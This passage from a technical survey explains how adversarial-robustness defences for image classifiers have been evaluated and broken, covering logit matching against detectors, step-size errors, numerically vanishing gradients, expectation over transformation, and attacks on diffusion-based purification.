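This is feature matching applied to the logits. The altered image $x'$ has logits close to those of a real image, so its value of $s_2$ is ordinary. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A slower version of the detector, which combined ten sources of noise, caught 10%. With ten checks, each one has to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

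They then averaged this matching objective over noise, which also dealt with $s_1$. Detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, so the detector accepted attacked images more reliably than clean ones. Roth and colleagues had used the same averaging, but with an unsuitable objective.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, broke the defence independently in almost the same way. They matched the average logits of ordinary images in the target class, both with and without noise. For comparison, they also ran PGD on CW's loss, with $\kappa$ set to 50 to produce confident errors. All of the attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The detection rates, at a false positive rate of 5% and with pixel values between −1 and 1, were:

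| Standard deviation of the noise | CW loss | CW loss averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Averaging helped somewhat at every noise level, but the detector still caught about half of the images or more. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on the logits of their own matched images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% when they attacked the new detector directly. The detectors seem to have learned patterns specific to particular attacks rather than a property that all adversarial examples share.

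This evidence comes from networks without adversarial training. Logit matching is harder on adversarially trained networks, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise detector would work on one.

### Attacks that stop too early

Some attacks have a reasonable objective but take too few steps, or steps that are too small. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks together and averaged their class probabilities. An extra loss term encouraged the networks to disagree about the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one. For a photograph of a dog, all three might give "dog" a probability of 0.7, but one would spread the rest over "car", "frog" and "ship", and another over "plane", "truck" and "cat". A change that pushes one network towards "frog" should then be less likely to push the others towards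 it.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, the ensemble kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble of three networks.

Nothing in this defence should make gradients misleading. It has no random sampling and no detector, and the only novelty is in the training. Tramèr and colleagues therefore suspected that the attack simply hadn't finished. Pang and colleagues had run PGD for 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

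| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack, repeated | 0% |

The largest drop came from changing the step size, which required no extra computation. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget can move a pixel value by at most the budget. PGD starts from a random point, so a value that begins near the bottom of its allowed range can't reach the top. This probably explains why the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, unexpectedly did slightly better than PGD in the original results, leaving 46.6% accuracy. BIM starts in the middle of the range and can just reach either end.

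Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not break the remaining 10% of images, but new random starts broke some of them and the Brendel-Bethge attack broke the rest. That attack works in the opposite direction to PGD, starting from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. So even when extra steps stop helping one attack, another may still do better.

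CW can also stop before it succeeds. Pang and colleagues reported its results at three values of the constant $c$, which sets the weight on causing a wrong label relative to keeping the change small. The ensemble's accuracy was 80.6% at 0.001, 54.9% at 0.01 and 25.6% at 0.1. CW has no fixed limit on the size of the change, and anyone allowed to change an image without limit can eventually get it misclassified, so these figures depend mostly on the choice of $c$. Pang and colleagues used 1,000 iterations, which Tramèr and colleagues considered rather few because CW also has to search for $c$.

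Croce and Hein designed APGD, a version of PGD, to make such mistakes less likely. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. With cross-entropy, APGD did better than all six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 models. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead built automatic checks for common optimisation failures.

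However, better settings can't make up for a bad objective. When Roth and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000, the rate at which their detector caught attacks hardly changed.

### Cross-entropy and extreme logits

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the classifier is very confident. For an image with true class $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

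where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Each term points towards a wrong class and away from the true one, and its weight is the probability of the wrong class. If the true class leads by 5, as the next-best class in a two-class problem sees it, the weight is about 0.007. If it leads by 100, the weight is about $4\times10^{-44}$.

$\ell_\infty$ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient is a problem only when limited numerical precision rounds parts of it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. The computed gradient then loses the part that pushes the true class down. At a lead of about 104, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is.

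Complex defences are prone to this because their logits are often sums of distances or log-probabilities, which can differ by hundreds. In the defence that compares an image with fixed reference points, the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Tramèr and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant. This can't change the predicted class, yet accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, a sign that the original attack had been failing for numerical reasons. Accuracy fell below 0.5% only when they dropped cross-entropy and directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's reference point. The error-correcting ensemble among the thirteen defences had a related numerical problem.

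Extreme logits can also defeat attacks on ordinary networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task was so easy that some networks became almost perfectly confident. For one standard network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test bubbles. Although the networks had no defence, some kept an accuracy above zero even when the attacker could change the image without limit.

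The usual remedy is the margin loss, which is CW's loss adapted to an untargeted attack:

$$\max_{i\neq y} z(x)_i - z(x)_y.$$

The margin loss compares logits directly, so no probability factor shrinks its gradient. It is also positive exactly when the label is wrong, whereas a given value of cross-entropy may or may not mean an error. But the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The result, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), stays the same when every logit is multiplied by the same number. A two-class problem has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify DLR to use it on ballots.

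Over 43 models, ordinary PGD at its best setting left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The gap between losses was much larger for some individual models. For one CIFAR-10 model, APGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. For another, the figures were 79.67% and 44.50%. Almost every entry of the second model's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

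Cross-entropy can also work if the attacker rescales the logits at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply them by $c = t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two largest logits, so that the gap always becomes $t$. While the image is still classified correctly, the most useful part of the gradient has the weight $c\,(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the rescaled probability of the true class. This weight is small if $c$ is very small, but also if $c$ is very large, because $p_y$ then approaches 1. The best $t$ is therefore an intermediate value, about 1.28 with two classes. Yu and colleagues found that choosing $t$ this way gave stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR.

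No single loss is always best. On all nine randomised models that Croce and Hein tested, attacks using cross-entropy left slightly lower accuracy than attacks using DLR. Trying both takes little compute, and a large gap between their results suggests a numerical problem. A detector may still flag the adversarial inputs even when the loss is better scaled, because PGD on the margin loss also keeps raising the wrong class's lead unless the attacker sets a limit.

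### Fooling the classifier without passing the detector

When a defence has a detector, the attacker's two conditions for an image $x'$ within the budget are

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad D(x') \leq \tau,$$

where $f(x')$ is the label, $D$ is now the detector's overall score and $\tau$ is its threshold. Standard PGD and CW aim only for the first. They can do this perfectly and still fail, as PGD did against the noise detector. It changed the label of nearly every image, but fewer than 1% of the attacked images got past the detector.

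A stronger attack on the label may even make things worse by making the attack easier to detect. Roth and colleagues weakened their attacks by reducing the perturbation budget or by restoring a random share of the pixels to their original values. The weaker attacks fooled the classifier less often but were also harder to detect. As the attack grew stronger, detection rose fast enough to make up for the classifier's extra mistakes. An evaluator who saw only the combined result might conclude that the defence was robust at every attack strength.

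CW's search for the smallest change causes a different problem. Each time a change produces a wrong label, CW lowers $c$ and looks for a smaller one. It discards larger changes that might have passed the detector while staying within the budget. At $\kappa = 0$, the images it keeps are barely over the decision boundary, so a detector that rejects uncertain predictions, such as the KL detector in the deep Bayes defence, would probably catch them.

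Raising $\kappa$ moves the image away from the decision boundary, but it is hard to choose one value that suits every image, because the top logit's usual lead over the others differs between classes and the noise detector has a separate threshold for each pair of classes. Logit matching avoids this choice by optimizing the image until all its logits are close to those of a real image.

Evaluators can find out which condition is failing by recording label changes and detector results separately. If few labels change, the attack on the classifier needs work. If most labels change but the detector rejects the images, more steps or another classification loss will probably not help, and the attacker needs an objective that accounts for the detector. There are exceptions. With the deep Bayes classifier, a better attack on the label also got past the KL detector most of the time, so it is worth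 testing the simple attack against the detector before building a more complicated one.

### Why several similar attacks add little evidence

Pang and colleagues tested their ensemble with many attacks, including BIM, PGD and MIM. At a budget of 0.01, these three left 46.6%, 48.4% and 52.1% accuracy. The agreement offers little reassurance because the three attacks are nearly the same. They all follow the sign of a cross-entropy gradient within the same budget. PGD adds a random start to BIM, and MIM adds a running total of past gradients. Pang and colleagues also used the same step size and only 10 steps for each, so the same mistake weakened all three.

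The attacks also fail on the ballot classifiers, but for a different reason. Mahmood and colleagues found that PGD, APGD and MIM all failed on their convolutional networks. When every gradient is zero, MIM's momentum can't help because its running total of gradients is also zero, and APGD's adaptive step size can't help either.

Comparing similar attacks is more informative when their results differ. For instance, the gap between PGD and MIM on the deep Bayes classifier showed that PGD was a weak attack there. Matching results would have been little evidence about whether a different kind of attack could do better.

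Attacks that work in different ways are less likely to share a fault. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. For one CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein measured the following:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
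| All four, counting an image as broken if any attack worked | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did best, so the gradients were probably misleading. The combined figure is lower than Square Attack's alone because the other attacks broke some images that it missed. An evaluator with time for three attacks would therefore learn more from PGD, Brendel-Bethge and Square Attack than from BIM, PGD and MIM. Even this mixture may fail against a randomised defence, because Square Attack, like SPSA, has to compare scores that vary at random.

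## Handling randomness in the defence

A randomised defence can give the same image different labels on different runs. The gradient from one run shows how to raise the loss for that run's random numbers, but the next run draws new ones. An attacked image may also fool the defence on only some runs, such as three in ten, so a single test at the end may count it as a success or a failure. An attack that stops at the first wrong label tends to stop when the random numbers happen to favour it, and the same image may fail when the attacker submits it.

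### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy, EOT, is to attack the average behaviour of the defence instead of a single run. Let $r$ stand for all the random numbers in one run, with distribution $p(r)$, and let $f_r$ be the classifier that results. The attacker tries to maximise the expected loss

$$J(x') = \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x'), y)\big] = \int L(f_r(x'), y)\,p(r)\,dr.$$

If $p(r)$ does not depend on $x'$ and the loss is smooth enough, the derivative can move inside the integral:

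$$\nabla J(x') = \int \nabla_{x'} L(f_r(x'), y)\,p(r)\,dr = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f_r(x'), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} L(f_{r_i}(x'), y).$$

The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, so the attacker can estimate it by averaging the gradients from $n$ independent draws of the defence's randomness. Athalye and colleagues take new draws at every step of the attack.

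Sometimes the distribution depends on the image. The deep Bayes classifier, for example, draws latent vectors with a mean $\mu(x')$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x')$ that its encoder computes from the image. The attacker can write each draw as $\eta = \mu(x') + \sigma(x')\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The distribution of $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the image, so the derivation applies again.

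The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, $n$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The success of $\ell_\infty$ PGD depends on how often each entry of the estimated gradient has the right sign. Suppose an entry averages 1 over all draws, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3. One draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, ten draws give it 85% of the time, and 40 draws give it 98% of the time. But a 200-step attack with 40 draws per step needs 8,000 gradients for each image instead of 200.

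When the defence has only one random number, optimising the attack against a few fixed values of it may be enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector for speech recognition that compares the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of its opening part. The detector picks the length of that part at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. They optimised the attack for 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and found that it also worked for the lengths in between.

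### Mixup Inference and the wrong kind of averaging

Mixup Inference is the defence that blends each image with randomly chosen others. It averages the logits over 15 blends:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} z(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k),$$

where each $s_k$ is a random image with a different predicted label from $x$. Blending shrinks the attacker's change to 60% of its size. The designers also hoped that moving so far from the original image would stop the change from working.

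The defence's original evaluation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 found 63.4% accuracy under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought this gap suspiciously small, because an attack that accounts for the defence should usually do much better. The gap was small because the adaptive attack, according to its source code, ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the resulting adversarial examples.

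Averaging the results of failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Suppose ten runs each push a pixel to the edge of its budget, five upwards and five downwards. The average leaves the pixel unchanged and its budget unused. Averaging the gradients instead gives a direction that works reasonably well across the random draws. PGD then takes a full-sized step in that direction and computes the next gradient from a better point.

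Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the gradient and ran 50 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the base model alone. They didn't need to average over repeated runs of the defence, because each run and its gradient already average over 15 blends. The base model's adversarial training accounts for nearly all the robustness that remained. More steps or repetitions might have removed the remaining 1.4-point advantage, but the blending made each attack require a lot of computation.

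### ME-Net

ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and then reconstructs the image with matrix estimation, which fills in a table of numbers from some of its entries. The classifier is trained on these reconstructions. ME-Net's designers attacked the defence with BPDA, leaving the deletion and reconstruction out of the gradient.

They also restarted the attack from several random points, but each step used only one random set of deleted pixels. Restarts can't make up for this, because every new run has gradients that are just as noisy. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack with 200 steps, and then averaged 40 gradients at each step:

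| ME-Net model | One gradient per step | 40 gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same network architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. This is probably because the designers generated the training examples with the weaker attack, which didn't find the most damaging changes to the inputs.

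The standard model's 15% accuracy under attack was also puzzling, since a network without adversarial training normally falls to about 0% at this budget. Tramèr and colleagues therefore attacked the network by itself, without deletion or reconstruction, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network moderately robust. This explains most of the remaining accuracy and suggests that even an attack that handled the randomness much better would lower accuracy by only a few more points.

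### One try or many

An attacker can also exploit randomness without any gradients, by submitting the same image repeatedly. If the defence gets an image wrong with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of at least one error in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a randomised classifier has a 5% chance of misclassifying an image on each independent try, the chance of at least one error is 51% after 14 tries and 90% after 45. The deep Bayes classifier misclassified unmodified images at least 5% of the time.

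The formula applies to one image, and using it on a test-set average can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, ten times on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. It was right 90.98% of the time on average, and right all ten times on 76.56% of the images. If every image had the same 9% chance of an error in each run, only 39% would have been classified correctly all ten times. The errors were therefore concentrated in a minority of images, and an evaluator has to run each image repeatedly to find those images.

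Wang and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 8/255 as 59.6% when the attacker had one try and 41.7% with ten. The difference comes from the 46.3% of images that fooled the defence on some runs but not others. They also proved that an unbiased estimate of robustness against $M$ tries requires at least $M$ runs per image. With fewer runs, the usual estimate tends to be too high.

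Both the 59.6% and the 41.7% could be correct, since they apply to attackers who get different numbers of tries. A login system may lock an account after a few failures, but a spammer can usually send the same message as often as they like. If a report gives a robust accuracy without the number of tries, readers can't tell which kind of attacker it applies to.

A randomised defence can be weaker against repeated tries than the same defence with fixed random numbers. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the nag factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The two versions have the same expected accuracy on one try, but each further try gives the randomised version another chance to make a mistake, while the fixed version repeats its answer. They tested this on randomised smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. Accuracy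 fell as the number of tries rose, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 copies.

This argument applies only to an attacker who resubmits the same image. An attacker who knows the fixed random numbers can compute the defence's exact gradients, which could make the fixed version much easier to attack in other ways.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is the most important current example of a randomised defence. To purify an image, DiffPure first adds noise,

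$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. It then removes the noise gradually with a diffusion model, in 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is supposed to drown out the attacker's change, and the diffusion model is supposed to restore a natural image. Most versions also add a little new noise at each denoising step.

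An attacker needs the gradient through all of these steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: gradients can vanish or explode, the calculation needs a lot of memory, and the result is very noisy. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every network evaluation until it has computed the gradient, so 100 evaluations can exceed a graphics card's memory.

Evaluators have tried several ways around the memory problem. BPDA skips the purifier when computing gradients. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the gradient, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. That paper instead proposes a surrogate, a purifier with fewer and larger steps that fits in memory. Checkpointing keeps the original steps but stores only the image after each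 one, and recomputes the rest when the gradient requires it. This gives the exact gradient but requires one extra pass through the purifier.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, wrote a new checkpointing program and compared it with published results. They also tested GDMP, a related defence that purifies each image four times and uses the original input to guide every denoising step. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same type of classifier, and the evaluators ran the defence once on each final image:

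| Gradient method | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the purifier | – | 90.06% |
| BPDA | – | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | – |
| Surrogate | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| *DiffAttack* | 46.88% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues' exact gradients | 48.05% | 19.53% |

Replacing the adjoint method lowered DiffPure's accuracy by more than 20 points. The choice of replacement made little difference, and the surrogate did almost as well as the exact gradient. For GDMP, the gap between BPDA and the surrogate was about 51 points. These comparisons are slightly uneven because the test images differed and Kassis and colleagues used 10 attack steps, compared with up to 100 in earlier work.

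Using more gradients per attack step also lowers the measured accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 20-step attacks on DiffPure and measured 69.04% accuracy with one gradient per step and 55.96% with ten. With 200 steps and 20 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 48.93%. This is close to the table's lowest figures and to the 45.83% that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* quotes from another re-evaluation, so DiffPure's accuracy against a single try is probably no higher than the high forties.

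Such attacks are slow. Liu and colleagues' strongest attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 ImageNet images. Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for one attack step with ten draws and 53 seconds with 128, so a 100-step attack with 128 draws can take almost an hour and a half per CIFAR-10 image. In their test on one image, repeated gradient calculations varied less as the number of draws rose to about 64, after which the variation levelled off. They recommend 64 to 128 draws for testing a new attack and regard ten as a practical minimum.

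### Errors in the gradient code

Gradients are exact only if the code that computes them is correct, and Kassis and colleagues found faults in earlier checkpointing programs. In one case, a widely used library stored the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the checkpointing code, so rounding made the code recalculate steps at slightly wrong times. These small errors built up over 100 steps. In a test on one image at DiffPure's normal settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

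The code for *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues' attack, had another fault. It computed the purified image with small steps but the gradient as if the steps were larger. Kassis and colleagues used their own code to rerun the ordinary full-gradient attack from that study, counting an image as broken if any of ten runs misclassified it. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19%, compared with 36.91% in the original study.

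In guided defences, the input also affects the guidance at every step, so the gradient has to follow those paths as well as the main one. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker who ignores the guidance has no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when one misclassified run was enough for the attack to succeed.

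These results also undermine the common argument that purification must remove the attack because a diffusion model outputs only natural images. The diffusion model is a neural network too, and the attacker's changes influence every denoising step, so following the expected gradient can steer the purifier towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### How many tries DiffPure survives

Kassis and colleagues also varied the number of runs used to judge each attack. They counted either any error as a success or only a wrong majority vote. For a larger classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was:

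| Runs | DiffPure, any error | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, any error | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The "any error" columns overstate how often an attacker with ten tries would succeed. Kassis and colleagues ran the defence ten times after every attack step, for up to 100 steps (1,000 runs), and stopped at the first error. An image with a 1% chance of an error on every run would almost certainly count as broken, but an attacker who submitted it ten times would succeed only about 10% of the time.

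A better test is to finish the attack and then try the final image on new random draws. Kassis and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with 20 draws per image, again counting an error on any draw as a failure of the defence. DiffPure kept 35.16% accuracy with the larger classifier and 30.86% with the smaller one. These figures are more useful for assessing the threat from a persistent attacker, although each comes from only 256 images, so it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

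Majority voting changes the defence itself. With more votes, the answer settles on the most likely label, so an attacker gains less by resubmitting the image. Voting over ten runs takes 6.5 seconds on a graphics card that can process them together, compared with 5.3 seconds for one run. Voting over 128 runs takes about 27 seconds. Even with 128 votes, DiffPure classified fewer than half of the images correctly under attack, compared with about 71% for the best adversarially trained network in Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests.

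### A dispute about averaging

Wang and colleagues argue that EOT can weaken an attack. Suppose half of the random draws fail only if a pixel gets brighter and the other half only if it gets darker. Their gradients cancel when averaged, so the attacker gets no direction to follow. An attacker who targeted only one half would fool the defence on 50% of runs, and at least once in ten runs 99.9% of the time. *DiffHammer* therefore gives more weight to the draws that seem to share a weakness.

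Kassis and colleagues reply that accurate gradients make this unnecessary. With their code and a majority vote over ten runs, DiffPure kept 38.28% accuracy under *DiffHammer* and 39.45% under plain averaging, a difference of three images. On GDMP, *DiffHammer* was clearly the weaker attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% under plain averaging.

When one error was enough, however, *DiffHammer* reduced DiffPure to 10.16%, while plain averaging reduced it to 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, but 18 images out of 256 is fairly large. A difference would also be expected if concentrating on the weakest draws helps an attacker who needs only one success. GDMP showed no such benefit, so the evidence is mixed. Plain averaging is the better default, and selective weighting is worth trying when the attacker has many tries.

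### Testing with fixed random numbers

Randomness makes it harder to tell whether an attack failed because the defence is robust. Lucas and colleagues note that it hides whether the loss is smooth and weakens gradient-free attacks. They recommend that designers also test a version with fixed random numbers. The evaluator can then check by brute force, trying a grid of points in a small slice of the allowed range and seeing whether PGD finds the same errors. On a deterministic defence known to mask gradients, one run of PGD found 63% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%.

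Researchers disagree about how to interpret this kind of test on DiffPure. Lucas and colleagues measured 88% accuracy for the original DiffPure and 67% when it used the same noise every time. Switching between just three noise patterns restored accuracy to 88%. They concluded that most of the robustness came from denoising, not from randomness.

Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave the attacker the random numbers for two variants of DiffPure, one that adds noise only at the start and one that adds it throughout. Both lost most of their robustness, but only when the attacker knew all the random numbers. The variant with noise throughout kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise.

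Liu and colleagues' account is more convincing. Lucas and colleagues used the original attack code, and an attack that leaves 88% accuracy is weak by later standards. They also treated the starting noise as the only random part of DiffPure, so their fixed version may have kept some randomness in the denoising steps.

A white-box attacker normally knows only the distribution of the random numbers, so a defence that scores low when the attacker knows the exact numbers may still hold without that knowledge. The low score does suggest that the purifier removes little of a well-aimed change, and that much of the defence's strength comes from making the attacker find one change that works for many random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* says the proper treatment of randomness in these evaluations is still under debate.

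### Purification in 2025 and 2026

The lowest figures for DiffPure come from a different threat model. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily mask. The attack limits the change using LPIPS rather than a norm. LPIPS measures how different two images look to people. Even with a majority vote over 128 runs, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is a serious weakness, but the figure can't be compared directly with results under a norm limit of 8/255.

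*TARO* (2026) reports 90.10% accuracy for a new purifier under this smooth attack, where a recent version of DiffPure scored 0%. The attack used 20 draws per step, far fewer than the 64 to 128 that Kassis and colleagues recommend for new methods. The purifier's own designers produced this result, and the history of DiffPure and MimicDiffusion is a good reason to expect a lower figure once other researchers attack it.

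Researchers are also adapting purifiers to the full-size page images that AI agents read. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compares a purifier that uses 200 network evaluations with versions that take four denoising steps. Shorter purifiers should be much easier to evaluate, because computing exact gradients through four steps takes far less memory and leaves more computing time for averaging gradients over random draws.

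## Finding the part of the defence that decides the outcome

Computing gradients through every part of a defence can take hours per image, and much of that work may be unnecessary. In the deep Bayes classifier, only one of the four terms in each score had much effect on the label, and attacking that term alone worked better than attacking the whole score. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one or two of the many parts mattered in several other defences too.

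They don't set out a single procedure for finding those parts, but their evaluations suggest this order of work:

1. Write out what the released code computes at test time, from the input to the label.
2. Cross out everything that matters only in training, including the theory behind the training loss.
3. For a sample of images, record the size of each remaining term and how much it differs between classes.
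4. Remove or freeze one part at a time, and check whether the labels change.
5. Attack the simplest version that still gives the same labels.
6. Run the attacked images through the untouched defence, and count only those that fool it.

The third step matters because a term's size says little about its influence. Suppose a defence adds three terms to score each class. For one photograph of a cat, the record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

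| Term | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | −310.2 | −310.9 | 0.7 |
| Label | −0.1 | −14.3 | 14.2 |
| Prior | −52.0 | −52.4 | 0.4 |

The reconstruction term is by far the largest, but the label term provides 14.2 points of the 15.3-point lead for "cat". An attack on the label term alone is therefore a sensible first try. Recording the terms on partly attacked images is also useful, because a term that hardly differs between classes on clean images may differ more once the attack has changed the image. For the same reason, a simplified copy of the defence can agree with it on every clean image and disagree on attacked ones.

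Removing parts of a defence can also show where its robustness comes from. In ME-Net, for instance, most of the accuracy that remained under attack came from the trained network, not from the random deletion of pixels.

### Max-Mahalanobis training

The researchers behind the diverse ensemble also proposed a defence that changes only the training loss. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from earlier work suggesting that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. They could not easily get more data, so they tried to pack the features of each class closely together, which would give each image many neighbours of its own class. Much of the paper derives how densely different losses pack the features. The loss they chose, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, is

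$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g(x) - \mu_y\rVert_2^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the network's feature vector and $\mu_y$ is a fixed centre for class $y$. All the centres have length 10 and lie as far apart as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron.

An evaluator can set nearly all of this aside. At test time, the defence gives an image the label of the nearest centre. Expanding the squared distance shows how little that involves:

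$$\lVert g(x)-\mu_i\rVert_2^2 = \lVert g(x)\rVert_2^2 + 100 - 2\,g(x)\cdot\mu_i.$$

The first two terms are the same for every class, so the label is the class with the largest $g(x)\cdot\mu_i$. The last layer of an ordinary network also multiplies the features by one weight vector per class. The finished defence is therefore an ordinary classifier with fixed weights in its last layer, and its structure gives no reason to expect gradient masking.

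The scale of the logits causes the numerical trouble described earlier. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is about 222, so an image whose features lie exactly on its class's centre has a logit of 0 for that class and about −222 for every other. Tramèr and colleagues avoided cross-entropy by minimising $\lVert g(x')-\mu_i\rVert_2^2$ for each wrong class $i$ in turn, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to below 0.5%.

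They say that the original evaluation used cross-entropy and had no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues say that their PGD attacks already used the distances. One attack pushed the features away from the true centre and reduced accuracy to 24.8%, and another pulled them towards a target centre and reduced it to 26.6%. The released code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, may explain the disagreement, since its attack uses the cross-entropy loss unless the user edits the loss by hand.

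If Pang and colleagues' account is right, attacking the part that decides the label was not enough by itself. Their untargeted attack maximised the distance from the true centre, which includes the term $\lVert g(x)\rVert_2^2$ that has no effect on the label. If the features start on the true centre and the attack doubles their length, the loss rises from 0 to 50, but the true class leads by even more. Pulling the features towards a wrong centre avoids this problem, because any features within about 7.4 of that centre must get its label. One wrong centre may be hard to reach from a given image, so trying all nine gives the attack many more chances.

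Pang and colleagues also ran the gradient-free attack SPSA. Accuracy was 37.0% under SPSA at its largest batch size, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD, and they took this as evidence against gradient masking. But both attacks maximised the same distance, so comparing them could not reveal a problem with that objective.

### The error-correcting ensemble

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami borrowed an idea from digital communication, where messages include redundant digits so that the receiver can correct errors. They gave each class a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and trained an ensemble to output the codeword of the right class. In the 32-digit version, four networks produce eight digits each. Any two codewords differ in 16 places, so an attacker must flip at least nine digits to make another class match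 better.

The networks' raw outputs $z$ first go through tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of class $k$ depends on how well the result matches its codeword $C_k$:

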